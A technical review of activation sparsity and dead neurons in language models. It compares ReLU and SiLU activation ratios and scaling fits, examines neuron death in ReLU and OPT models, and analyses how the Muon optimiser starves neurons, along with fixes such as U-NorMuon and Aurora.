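For the 2.4B model, the share of active neurons starts at exp(−3.46) + 0.0648, or 9.6%. At 800 billion tokens, cD^α is about 4.3, so the exponential term has shrunk to 0.0004 and the share is 6.5%. The number of active neurons per token therefore falls by about a third over the whole run. The fall starts slowly because the curve is flat at first when α is above 1. Only a sixth of it has happened by 100 billion tokens, and half by about 240 billion.

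The share of firing neurons differs much more between the two activation functions than it changes with training data for either one. Its limit is 6% to 8% for ReLU and 38% to 41% for SiLU, so a SiLU model uses five to seven times as many neurons per token. The extra neurons bring little benefit: at 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU model averaged 60.0% on commonsense reasoning and 53.2% on reading comprehension, compared with 59.6% and 54.8% for the SiLU model.

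On the 0.8B ReLU model, CETT-PPL-1% gives a share of active neurons 61% lower than a plain count of nonzero outputs, so the model's limit of 7.2% corresponds to about 18% by the plain count. Cetin and colleagues independently found a similar share by counting nonzero activations in a gated ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens with no penalty on activations. In that model, 911 of 5,632 neurons, or 16%, were active per token.

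A ReLU neuron whose input is below zero on a token gets no gradient from that token that could make it fire again, while a SiLU neuron still gets some. This helps explain why SiLU models are less sparse, but not why their activation ratio keeps rising for tens of billions of tokens. The gradient argument of Li and colleagues doesn't explain the rise either, since it concerns ReLU at the very start of training.

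Luo and colleagues also found that the activation ratio converged much more slowly than the loss. They took this as a sign that neurons go on specialising when the loss has almost stopped changing, and they suggest that developers could use the ratio to monitor progress late in a long run. The measurement supports only the weaker conclusion that the inside of the model is still changing, because in a ReLU model the ratio would also fall if some neurons died while the rest behaved as before.

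### Model size and shape

Model size has little effect on the limits. Among the ReLU models, the limit rises from 6.1% at 0.1 billion parameters to 7.8% at 1.2 billion, but is 6.5% at 2.4 billion. Among the SiLU models, it falls from 40.9% to 38.2% as size increases. Luo and colleagues also compared the activation ratios of 71,549 vocabulary tokens and found that most had similar ratios in models of different sizes. Averaged over the whole model, how often neurons fire was also similar across sizes on four datasets, but the distribution of firing frequencies in the first and last layers varied with size.

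Luo and colleagues report that smaller models approach their limits faster. They base this on the fitted curves, which are much steeper for small models when plotted against tokens per parameter. Speed can also be measured by when each curve comes within one percentage point of its limit. For the ReLU models, this happens at about 36 billion tokens for 0.1B, 50 billion for 0.4B, 151 billion for 1.2B and 336 billion for 2.4B. Relative to its size, however, the 0.1B model is the slowest, at roughly 360 tokens per parameter, compared with 125 to 220 for the others. The smallest SiLU model is the slowest of its group even in total tokens, at about 127 billion, compared with 37 to 62 billion for the larger ones.

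Their explanation for the faster convergence treats specialisation as a sorting problem. Suppose the neurons of a layer have to sort themselves into groups, one for each function, and a neuron can belong to several groups or to none. If group i takes t_i of the d neurons, the number of possible arrangements is

T(d) = product over groups i of d! / (t_i! (d − t_i)!)

Luo and colleagues assume that each function takes the same share of neurons in a small model as in a large one, which fits the similar firing patterns they found. Under that assumption, the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly with width. There are 252 ways to choose half of 10 neurons and 184,756 ways to choose half of 20. They argue that a larger model therefore needs more training to reach a stable arrangement.

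The weak point is inferring training time from the number of arrangements. An optimiser follows the gradient from wherever it starts rather than trying arrangements one after another. Many of the arrangements are also equivalent, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Widening a layer greatly increases both the total number of arrangements and the number that would work equally well.

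The shape of a model has a clearer effect than its size. Luo and colleagues trained the 0.1B ReLU model with nine width-depth ratios (the length of the residual-stream vector divided by the number of layers). The limit of the activation ratio rose linearly with the width-depth ratio up to about 114, so deep, narrow models were sparser. Beyond 114, the limit fluctuated around 8%. Very deep, narrow models trained badly, and the best training results came at width-depth ratios between 74 and 282.

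Li and colleagues had seen something similar in T5. When they added layers and kept the width fixed, the share of active neurons fell, to below 1% in many of the middle layers of a 32-layer model. When they widened the MLP layers instead, the share fell but the number of active neurons rose. The models in the main comparison by Luo and colleagues all had width-depth ratios between 48 and 56, in the range where shape matters. Their finding that size has little effect therefore applies to models that keep the same proportions as they grow, which real model families often don't do.

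### How far to trust the fitted curves

Luo and colleagues left the warm-up stage out of their fits, so the curves describe the slow change after the early drop and do not hold when extended back to the start of training. For the 0.1B ReLU model, the formula gives an activation ratio of 105% at zero tokens. For the 0.8B SiLU model, it gives a negative ratio before about 1.5 billion tokens. The 2.4B model's starting value of 9.6% is possible, but it also comes from extending the curve backwards, and it is far below the share in an untrained ReLU layer, where about half of the neurons fire.

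Each model has its own fit, so the coefficients for one size can't be used to forecast the curve for another. Across the ReLU models, α rises steadily with size, from 0.10 to 1.53, and c varies by a factor of about 20,000. The exponential term shrinks fastest at the start of training when α is below 1, but barely changes at first and drops later when α is clearly above 1. The steady rise in α may point to a rule, but Luo and colleagues don't propose one.

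Some of this variation probably comes from the fitting, because different combinations of constants can produce similar curves. The 0.2B and 0.4B ReLU models have exponents of 0.449 and 0.683, and their values of c differ by a factor of 3.6, yet both curves lie about 2.1 percentage points above their limits at 10 billion tokens and about 0.5 points above them at 100 billion. Readers can therefore infer little about a model from its exponent alone. Luo and colleagues report no error ranges for the constants, so readers also can't tell how tightly the data determine them.

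Another uncertainty comes from applying the permitted error found on the last five checkpoints to all earlier ones. If an early checkpoint could tolerate a larger error before its perplexity rose by 1%, a separate search for that checkpoint would give a lower activation ratio. The decline in ReLU models would then be smaller and the rise in SiLU models larger. If early checkpoints tolerated less error, both effects would be reversed. Running the search separately on a few early checkpoints would resolve this, but the readings would be noisier.

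Each trend has the same direction at every model size, so none of this casts doubt on the directions. The ReLU limit is also well supported at 2.4 billion parameters, because the fitted curve is within 0.05 percentage points of it by the end of that run. It is more doubtful whether the numbers apply to other training data. Luo and colleagues warn that the data mixture could considerably affect sparsity, and that even the form of the law may differ between datasets.

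### Sparsity in current gated models

Nobody has published curves like these for the large gated models in current use. Szatkowski and colleagues instead compared finished models by the sparsity each could tolerate (its critical sparsity). The table gives their results for the product of the gate and the neuron's other factor, both for models straight after pretraining and for instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests.

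| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |

Instruction tuning shifts critical sparsity by up to 11 points, raising it in the larger Gemma and Llama models and lowering it in some Qwen models. In Luo and colleagues' 1.2B SiLU model, the activation ratio rises by about 5 points between 10 and 100 billion tokens. The data used in the last stage of training may therefore affect sparsity as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining data. Researchers can't separate the two effects if they measure only the released chat version of a model.

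Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, most clearly in the Gemma family. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the activations of larger models varied along fewer independent directions relative to their width, which suggests more redundancy. These results may not conflict with the weak effect of size that Luo and colleagues found, because the two studies overlap only near 1 billion parameters and the SiLU models of Luo and colleagues also became slightly sparser with size. The Gemma models also differ in width-depth ratio, which is 44 for Gemma3-1B and 87 for Gemma3-27B, but going by the 0.1B ReLU results, that difference should have made the larger model less sparse.

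Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training tokens. The SiLU law predicts that a heavily overtrained model will be somewhat less sparse than a briefly trained one. Consistent with this, Llama3.2-1B tolerates only 44% sparsity, compared with the 62% implied by the limit for the 1.2B SiLU model. However, one figure is based on task accuracy and the other on perplexity, and the rules for choosing which neurons to drop also differ, so the gap may have nothing to do with the length of training.

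Sparsity varies widely between tasks in dense models, but Szatkowski and colleagues found that average sparsity was very similar from task to task in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The researchers suggest that the differences between tasks average out over the large number of experts.

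Developers can also impose sparsity from the start by keeping only the largest activations at every training step. In *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in both attention and MLP layers, and varied model size, sparsity and token budget. The loss in quality compared with dense models shrank as the models grew and depended little on the number of training tokens. So a fixed limit on active neurons does not seem to reduce quality more with further training, even if the number of active neurons would drift up or down over a long run without the limit.

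## How neurons die in ReLU models

A layer's activation ratio can fall because its neurons fire less often or because some of them die, meaning they stop firing altogether. In ReLU models, most of a layer's neurons can die, mainly early in training. A dead neuron gets no gradient from the loss, but changes elsewhere in the network sometimes revive it.

### Zero gradients and revival

The input to a ReLU neuron is z = x · w_in + b, where b is a learned bias. When z is negative on a token, the input weights get no gradient from the loss. The output weights get none either, because their gradient is proportional to the activation, which is zero. A neuron whose z is negative on every token of a batch therefore learns nothing from that batch. If z is negative on all the training text, the loss never changes the neuron's weights again. The same is true of a ReGLU neuron whose gate value is always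 negative, since none of its three weight vectors gets a gradient.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every optimiser step, still acts on a dead neuron but rarely revives it. Shrinking w_in brings x · w_in closer to zero without changing its sign, so a neuron with a zero or negative bias stays dead. A neuron with a positive bias can become active again, because z approaches b.

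A dead neuron can also revive if the vectors x change. Suppose a neuron has w_in = (1, −1) and no bias, and its training text contains only two tokens, with vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its inputs are −1 and −2, so it is dead. If an earlier layer then learns to add 1.5 to the first coordinate, the inputs become 0.5 and −0.5, so the neuron fires on the first token and starts learning again. As Wild and Anderson point out, this can happen even in the first MLP layer, because its input comes from the token embeddings and an attention layer, which both change during training. Such a revival is a side effect of the earlier layers changing to improve the output of live neurons, since no gradient passes through the dead one.

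A training penalty that depends only on the weights can still change the weights of dead neurons. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a penalty that keeps a layer's weight vectors close to perpendicular. When the live neurons' vectors move, the penalty rotates the dead neurons' vectors too, and some of the dead neurons may start firing again.

### Gains and losses by layer

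Wild and Anderson tracked neuron deaths and revivals over a whole training run of the six-layer ReLU model described earlier, which has 32,768 neurons per layer. They compared the neurons that fired in the first batch of 8,192 tokens with those that fired in a batch at the end. The last column of the table shows the share of initially silent neurons that later began firing, calculated from their figures.

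| Layer | Fired at the start | Fell silent | Began firing | Fired at the end | Initially silent neurons that began firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 97.0% | 83.8% | 0.05% | 13.2% | 2% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 79.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 71.0% | 29% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 39% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 10.6% | 8.5% | 86.1% | 72% |
| 5 (last) | 87.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% | 95.6% | 98% |

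The first layer lost more than four-fifths of its neurons, while the last layer ended with more active neurons than it started with. Revival became steadily more common with depth. This would make sense if revival depends on changes in the layers below, because the last layer has five full blocks beneath it and the first has none. Wild and Anderson mention this explanation, but also suggest that later layers may learn features that need more neurons.

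Some neurons were silent before training began, and later layers had more of them, although all layers started with the same kind of random weights. Wild and Anderson infer that even untrained layers shift the vectors they pass on so that some later neurons receive only negative inputs. They estimate that about 5% of a layer's neurons started silent and never fired, and suggest that better starting weights might recover them.

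Few neurons stopped firing in the first 8,000 steps. Then the number of active neurons in the first layer dropped steeply, and the number in every layer was roughly stable by step 70,000 of a million. During the drop, the first layer's remaining neurons began to fire more often, while neurons in the other layers fired less often. By the end of training, among neurons that fired at least once in a sequence, the median neuron fired on 13.5% of tokens in the first layer and on 0.5% to 1.7% in the others.

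Wild and Anderson explain this contrast with two idealised ways of coding information. A layer can use a small set of neurons on nearly every token and convey information through the size of their activations, or it can use a large set and do so through which few of them are active. They think the first layer moves towards the first code and the last layers towards the second. The first layer would then need few neurons, so the rest could stop firing without harm.

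### Accident or adaptation

The older explanation is that neurons die by chance. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) described random fluctuations that push live neurons into the silent region, where they tend to stay for a very long time. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) proposed overly large update steps as one cause, since the whole network usually shares a single learning rate, which may be too high for some neurons.

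Experiments on image classifiers support this account. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and found that the number of dead neurons rose suddenly early in training and that very few recovered later. More neurons died with higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger penalties on large weights.

They also trained small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits using only the random part of the gradient, which comes from computing it on a small batch instead of the whole dataset. About as many neurons died as in normal training, even though these updates contained no consistent signal about the task. When the researchers used Gaussian noise instead, far fewer neurons died. Their explanation is that gradient noise changes only the weights of live neurons, whereas Gaussian noise also changes the weights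 of dead ones and so can revive them.

*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that when a wide network with one hidden layer is trained on purely random labels, a high enough learning rate will almost certainly make every hidden neuron output zero on every input. If the learning rate is low enough, every input still activates at least one neuron.

Wild and Anderson argue that accidents can't explain why neurons died in their language model. If the deaths were accidental, they should occur at a similar rate throughout training or become more common at higher learning rates. But few neurons died in the first 8,000 steps, when, they say, the learning rate was highest.

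That description is misleading. The learning rate climbed from zero to its peak over the first 5,000 steps, so its average over the first 8,000 was only about two-thirds of the peak. It then followed a cosine curve, which falls very slowly at first. If the curve covered the full million steps, the learning rate was still about 99% of its peak at step 70,000, so nearly all the deaths happened at close to the highest learning rate. The timing is still evidence against a constant risk of accidents, because the active share in each layer stopped changing much by step 70,000, while the learning rate was still high. Accidents could produce the same pattern if a limited group of vulnerable neurons died first, but that is an extra assumption.

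Wild and Anderson also trained the model with four different peak learning rates. The table gives the share of neurons that fired in a batch at the end of each run.

| Layer | Peak 0.001 | Peak 0.002 | Peak 0.003 | Peak 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4% | 24.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |
| 1 | 93.4% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 55.8% | 63.5% | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 79.6% |
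| 4 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| All layers | 77.2% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% |

The overall silent share rises from 23% to 30% as the peak learning rate goes from 0.001 to 0.003, as expected if neurons die by accident. It doesn't rise further at 0.005. Layers 1, 4 and 5 lose more neurons at every increase, but layer 2 loses fewer. A higher learning rate therefore seems to cause deaths in some layers, while something else makes the first layer always lose the most.

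Random variation between runs may explain part of these differences. In a separate experiment with Wild and Anderson's standard setting, the first layer ended with 22.7% of its neurons in use, compared with 13.3% in the main run. That gap is almost as large as the one between peak learning rates of 0.002 and 0.003.

A separate experiment tested whether the unused neurons were surplus. Wild and Anderson counted the neurons in use in each layer at the end of the run, then trained a new model with only that many in each layer.

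| Layer | Available, first run | In use, first run | Available, second run | In use, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 | 22.7% | 7,455 | 18.2% |
| 1 | 32,768 | 75.7% | 24,807 | 74.6% |
| 2 | 32,768 | 69.4% | 22,743 | 70.6% |
| 3 | 32,768 | 74.7% | 24,478 | 79.4% |
| 4 | 32,768 | 85.2% | 27,926 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 98.2% | 32,200 | 98.5% |

Each layer of the second model left a similar share of its neurons unused as in the first model, and the number of active neurons in the first layer fell to 1,364. If each layer needed a fixed number of neurons, the second model should have used nearly all of them. The second model also performed substantially worse.

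This result differs from that of the earlier masking test, in which switching off the silent neurons at step 50,000 did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy held because training had by then determined which neurons the model would use, and the masking removed only the others. A model that starts narrow has fewer random weight vectors from which useful neurons can develop. Wild and Anderson suggest that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its random starting points, so a smaller layer ends up with proportionally fewer working neurons.

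Under this hypothesis, a neuron's starting weights largely determine whether it dies, and chance events during training matter less. One could test this by training two models from the same starting weights on the same text in different orders. Mostly the same neurons should die in both runs if the hypothesis is right, whereas if deaths depend on chance events during training, the two sets of dead neurons should overlap little more than random sets would, at least within a layer.

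For now, it is easier to combine the two accounts than to separate them. The zero gradient explains why neurons stay dead, and noise can clearly kill them in image networks. But noise alone does not obviously explain why one layer loses 84% of its neurons while another gains some under the same optimiser.

### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita and colleagues counted dead neurons in much larger language models, Meta's OPT family, which uses plain ReLU layers. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead on their sample of over 20 million tokens. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. Practically all the dead neurons were in the first half of each network. Dewulf and colleagues, using their gradient-based test, also found dead neurons mostly in the early layers of Rnj-1, with fewer than 0.1% of neurons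 dead in each layer beyond the tenth.

Voita and colleagues explain the pattern by the kind of information each layer handles. Early layers handle simple patterns such as individual words and short phrases. These are relatively few, so a large model can have neurons for many of them and still have some left over. Later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the available neurons.

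This doesn't fit easily with Wild and Anderson's finding that the layer with the most silent neurons in their model was also the one where the remaining neurons fired most often, whereas in OPT the live neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons. Since both studies found deaths concentrated near the input despite this difference, the type of code in a layer can't yet explain why its neurons die.

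The trend with size is also hard to interpret because the OPT models, like the Pythia models, were all trained on the same number of tokens. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of about 180 billion tokens and a learning rate that declines over 300 billion. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) reports that each model trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique, so the models went through the collection about 1.7 times. The table uses the full 300 billion, with layer widths from *μ-MoE* (2025).

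| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Layers | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3,072 | 12 | 2,400 | 0.0006 | 0.5 million |
| 350M | 4,096 | 24 | 860 | 0.0003 | 0.5 million |
| 1.3B | 8,192 | 24 | 230 | 0.0002 | 1 million |
| 2.7B | 10,240 | 32 | 110 | 0.00016 | 1 million |
| 6.7B | 16,384 | 32 | 45 | 0.00012 | 2 million |
| 13B | 20,480 | 40 | 23 | 0.0001 | 4 million |
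| 30B | 28,672 | 48 | 10 | 0.0001 | 4 million |
| 66B | 36,864 | 64 | 4.5 | 0.00008 | 2 million |

The smallest model had over 500 times as many tokens per parameter as the 66B model, so either size or training length could explain the trend. If training length is the cause, many dead neurons in the undertrained 66B model might have become active with more training.

Evidence from smaller models makes this unlikely. In Wild and Anderson's run, tokens per parameter rose about 14-fold between step 70,000 and the end, while the share of neurons in use stayed roughly stable. They also compared models with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per layer and found that the wider ones used a smaller share. Deeper models tended to use a larger share, so if size is responsible for the trend in OPT, width is a more likely cause than depth. But these models were all small, and what holds for a six-layer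 network may not hold for one with 64 layers.

Larger OPT models were also trained with lower learning rates and larger batches. At a fixed width, both changes should make accidental deaths less likely, but a neuron in a wider model has more weights, and their changes can add up. OPT used AdamW, an optimiser that typically changes each weight by about the learning rate or less at each step. If all these changes push a neuron's input in the same direction, the largest shift is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of entries in x. That product is 0.46 for the 125M model (0.0006 × 768) and 0.74 for the 66B model (0.00008 × 9,216). By this rough measure, a single step could disturb a neuron more in the 66B model than in the 125M model.

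The 350M model doesn't follow the trend, as it has no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues attribute this to where it applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector x. The 350M model applies it after each attention and MLP layer, whereas the other OPT models apply it before. With only one such model, they couldn't isolate the cause, but the exception shows that size and training length are not enough to predict how many neurons die.

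Intermediate checkpoints could help separate the effects of model size from those of training length. Xia and colleagues obtained them from OPT's developers for six sizes, including 125M, 6.7B and 30B. Comparing sizes at equal tokens per parameter would still be awkward at the extremes, because the 125M model reaches 4.5 tokens per parameter after only 0.6 billion tokens, shortly after its learning rate peaks. Comparing them at equal perplexity may be better, since Xia and colleagues found that OPT models of different sizes make similar predictions at the same perplexity.

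Voita and colleagues studied how training length, at a fixed model size, affects another type of neuron, which switches on and off at regular intervals along the sequence and helps to encode a token's position. They trained a 125M model on a smaller dataset and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had these neurons only after 300,000 batches. Live neurons can thus take on new functions late in training, which fits Luo and colleagues' view that neurons keep specialising at that stage.

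### Deaths under a sparsity penalty

Cetin and colleagues caused large numbers of deaths as a side effect of making ReLU models sparser on purpose. They added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the average absolute value of the activations, to the usual loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average of |h| over all neurons, tokens and layers)

Here h is the activation of a gated neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every active h towards zero with the same force, however small h is. If a neuron does little to improve predictions, the prediction loss does little to counter this push. Once the gate is at zero, neither part of the loss gives the neuron a gradient, so the penalty can't reactivate a neuron it has helped to silence.

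With the recommended penalty strength, λ = 0.00002, more than 30% of neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter model were counted as dead because they stayed inactive throughout one training step. The average number of active neurons per token fell from 911 to 29 out of 5,632 in each layer, yet accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%, and the loss rose slightly, from 2.255 to 2.297. Stronger penalties produced more dead neurons.

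The number of dead neurons and the activation ratio both settled after about 1,000 steps, or 1 billion tokens. By then the model had trained on 0.7 tokens per parameter, compared with about 21 by the end of the run. The learning rate had reached its peak only 400 steps earlier. Most of the deaths therefore happened before the model had learned much about language.

Because the neurons died so early, Cetin and colleagues tried introducing the penalty later. They trained a model for 5,000 steps without it, then raised λ steadily over the next 5,000 steps to 0.0003, 15 times the recommended value. Almost no neurons died, probably because most were already contributing to predictions by step 5,000, so the prediction loss counteracted the penalty whenever it pushed their activations towards zero.

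The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differed in how sparse they became. The model with the late start ended with 108 active neurons per token despite its much stronger penalty, compared with 29 for the other model. A penalty strong enough to reach 29 might have killed more neurons, but Cetin and colleagues found that stronger penalties made training unstable. Even so, the stronger penalty that started later led to far fewer dead neurons than the weaker one that started earlier. The number of dead neurons at the end of a run therefore depends on the order of events in training as well as on the final settings.

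Their other remedy, reinitialising dead neurons, kept the recommended penalty from the start. After every training step, they replaced the gate weights of each dead neuron with a mixture:

new w_gate = 0.9 × old w_gate + 0.1 × random noise

The noise had the same spread as the model's starting weights. A silent neuron gradually got a new random direction until it fired again, and after seven silent steps it would have kept about half of its old gate vector. This treatment also removed nearly all dead neurons, yet the model still averaged 29 active neurons per token.

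Keeping these neurons alive barely improved the model. Its loss was 2.298, practically the same as with the dead neurons, and its average accuracy rose 0.4 points to 46.6%, which could be chance. Some of the revived neurons may also have fired only because of their new random weights, without learning anything useful. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the model apparently performed about as well without the lost neurons. Cetin and colleagues suggest that preventing deaths could matter more at higher sparsity, where performance begins to decline.

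## How an optimiser can starve neurons of updates

Unlike a ReLU neuron that never fires, a neuron with a smooth activation function such as SiLU almost always gets some gradient. It can still stop learning if the optimiser keeps turning a weak gradient into very small weight updates. Dewulf and colleagues found such neurons in models trained with Muon, an optimiser used for large models including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

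### How Muon computes an update

AdamW, the optimiser behind the OPT models, scales the update of each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum matrix M, and splits it by singular value decomposition:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length one. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strong M is along each direction. Muon drops Σ and changes the weights W by what remains, called the polar factor, times the learning rate η:

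new W = old W − η U Vᵀ

A few directions usually dominate the raw momentum, while in the polar factor all directions are equally strong. Muon approximates the polar factor with several rounds of matrix multiplication, which is fast enough for large models.

An update with equal strength in every direction can still change some neurons much more than others. In the matrix of input weights, each row belongs to one neuron and each column to one coordinate of the residual stream. An MLP layer usually has more neurons (m) than the residual stream has coordinates (n), often four times as many, so the matrix is tall. The squared lengths of the polar factor's rows add up to n, so the m neurons share a fixed total and some may get almost none of it. In a square or wide matrix of full rank, every row of the exact polar factor has length one, so all neurons get updates of the same size.

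### Leverage scores and a weak row

A neuron's share of this total is its leverage score, the squared length of its row in U:

ℓ_i = ‖U_i‖²

Multiplying by Vᵀ doesn't change the row's length, so for a tall matrix the leverage score ℓ_i is also the squared length of row i in the polar factor. The average score is n/m. Because the score is a squared length, a neuron with 1% of the average leverage gets an update a tenth as long as that of a neuron with average leverage.

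Dewulf and colleagues prove a limit on the leverage of a neuron with a weak gradient. If row i of M has length at most ε, and σ is the smallest singular value of M, then

ℓ_i ≤ ε² / σ²

Row i of M is U_i Σ Vᵀ, and Σ multiplies each coordinate of U_i by at least σ. Row i of M is therefore at least σ times as long as U_i, so if a row of M is short, the corresponding row of U must be short too.

Consider a layer with three neurons and two inputs, in which the third neuron has a weak gradient.

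| Neuron | Row of M | Length | Row of the polar factor | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.24 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.999 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 2.24 | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.999 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 | (0.035, 0) | 0.001 |

The two columns of M are perpendicular, so its singular values are the column lengths, 2.83 and 1.41, and dividing each column by its length gives the polar factor. The bound on neuron 3's leverage is 0.1² / 1.41² = 0.005, and the actual value is 0.00125, or 0.2% of the average. The neuron's momentum row is 22 times shorter than the other neurons' rows, and its update is 28 times shorter than theirs. If the gradients stayed like this, AdamW would move neuron 3's first weight about as far as neuron 1's.

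The bound is useful only if σ is not too small. Suppose the rows were (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0.1). The smallest singular value would then be 0.1 and the bound would be 1. Neuron 3 would have a leverage of 1, twice that of each of the others, and would get the largest update in the layer because no other neuron has a gradient in its direction. Muon therefore starves a neuron when its gradient is weak and lies in directions where other neurons have much stronger gradients.

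### How the imbalance lasts

A small update at one step does little harm, but Dewulf and colleagues argue that the imbalance sustains itself. The structure of a neuron makes this plausible. The gradient on its input weights depends on its output weights, and the gradient on its output weights is proportional to its activation, so a neuron with weak weights on both sides gets weak gradients on both sides. Muon turns the weak gradient on the input weights into a small update, and the neuron is still weak at the next step.

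Their experiments support this account. They trained models with 340 million and 1.1 billion non-embedding parameters on 100 billion tokens each, or about 290 and 90 tokens per parameter, well past the compute-optimal ratio. With Muon, the leverage scores formed two groups, one near the average of n/m and one near zero. After some instability early in training, this distribution stayed mostly the same. In these runs, the number of starved neurons soon after the unstable period should therefore be close to the final number, even though activation ratios can drift for hundreds of billions of tokens.

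They then changed only how the optimiser handles tall matrices. Their variant, U-NorMuon, divides each row of the polar factor by its own length, so that every neuron in the layer gets an update of the same size. No dead neurons appeared in any of their settings, and the leverage scores clustered around the average.

With U-NorMuon, the rows of the momentum matrix also became more even as training went on, so the correction became smaller. This is good evidence for the feedback loop. If some neurons had weak gradients only because they weren't useful to the model, we would not expect equal updates to even out the gradients. The output weights also became more even, although both optimisers treat that matrix in the same way. Dewulf and colleagues suggest that starved input weights had been weakening the gradient on the output weights.

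In a model with squared ReLU, the neurons with the lowest leverage also collapsed early under Muon and never recovered. Squared ReLU neurons can also die because their gradients are exactly zero, so this run alone wouldn't identify the cause. But U-NorMuon prevented the collapse here too, which suggests that the optimiser caused it.

### What the lost neurons cost

Preventing these deaths improved the loss more clearly than it improved benchmark scores. At 340 million parameters, U-NorMuon lowered the validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561. At 1.1 billion, it averaged 55.5% on eight benchmarks, slightly below plain Muon's 56.0%. Cetin and colleagues similarly gained almost nothing from reviving nearly all the dead neurons in a ReLU model.

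Dewulf and colleagues attribute part of this to a side effect of dividing each row by its length, which moves the update away from the polar factor. A tall matrix with m rows and n columns can't have both perpendicular columns of length one and rows of length one, because its squared entries would have to add up to both n and m. Their main proposal, Aurora, aims to give every row a squared length of n/m, which is compatible with such columns. It alternates between evening out the rows and recomputing the polar factor, usually for two or three rounds.

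At 1.1 billion parameters, the model trained with Aurora averaged 57.2% across eight benchmarks. Almost all of its lead over Muon came from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where it scored 38.8% and Muon scored 29.7%. On the other seven, the average difference was 0.1 points. U-NorMuon also eliminated the dead neurons but scored only 29.1% on MMLU, so Aurora's gain can't come from the additional live neurons alone.

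The loss gap between Aurora and Muon grew as Dewulf and colleagues widened the MLP layers. This fits the theory, since more neurons share the same total leverage in a wider layer. That sharing may also help explain why wider layers leave a larger share of neurons unused, although Wild and Anderson saw this in ReLU models, where neurons can die for other reasons. The models of different widths also had different numbers of parameters.

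### Dead neurons in two open models

Dewulf and colleagues looked for the same problem in two released models trained with Muon. In Rnj-1, 1.1% of neurons were dead, mostly in the early layers. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3 billion. Its first layer is an ordinary dense MLP with 8,192 neurons, and about 28.6% of these were dead. The count in that layer ranged from 2,338 to 2,341 across four datasets (two of web text, one of code and one of mathematics), and at least 99.8% of the dead neurons were the same each time.

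The two percentages are not comparable because one covers a whole model and the other a single layer at the depth where dead neurons are most common. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the share also depends strongly on model size and the scale of the starting weights.

In the later layers of Laguna-XS.2, each expert has fewer neurons than inputs, so its input matrices are wide. The theory predicts even updates there, and the researchers found no dead neurons in these experts. Depth could be part of the reason, since later layers tend to have fewer dead neurons. But in Rnj-1 dead neurons extended over roughly the first ten layers, so depth alone is a less convincing explanation for the change in Laguna-XS.2 right after the first layer.

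The theory doesn't explain why early layers are affected most, because Muon applies the same rule to tall matrices at every depth. The OPT models, which were trained with AdamW, also had nearly all their dead neurons in the first half of the network. Something else probably makes gradients uneven in early layers, and Muon may then preserve that unevenness.

All of this evidence from released models comes from checks made after training, which can misclassify a neuron with a stable feature as dead. These checks also can't show when the neurons died or whether they were useful earlier.

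### Replications and disputes

*NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which predates Aurora, independently reports that Muon updates neurons unevenly. In an MLP input matrix examined midway through the training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the size of the update varied widely from neuron to neuron under Muon but was much more uniform under AdamW. The paper's optimiser, also called NorMuon, evens out the rows of the update using a running average of their past sizes. It needed about 11% less training than Muon to reach the same result.

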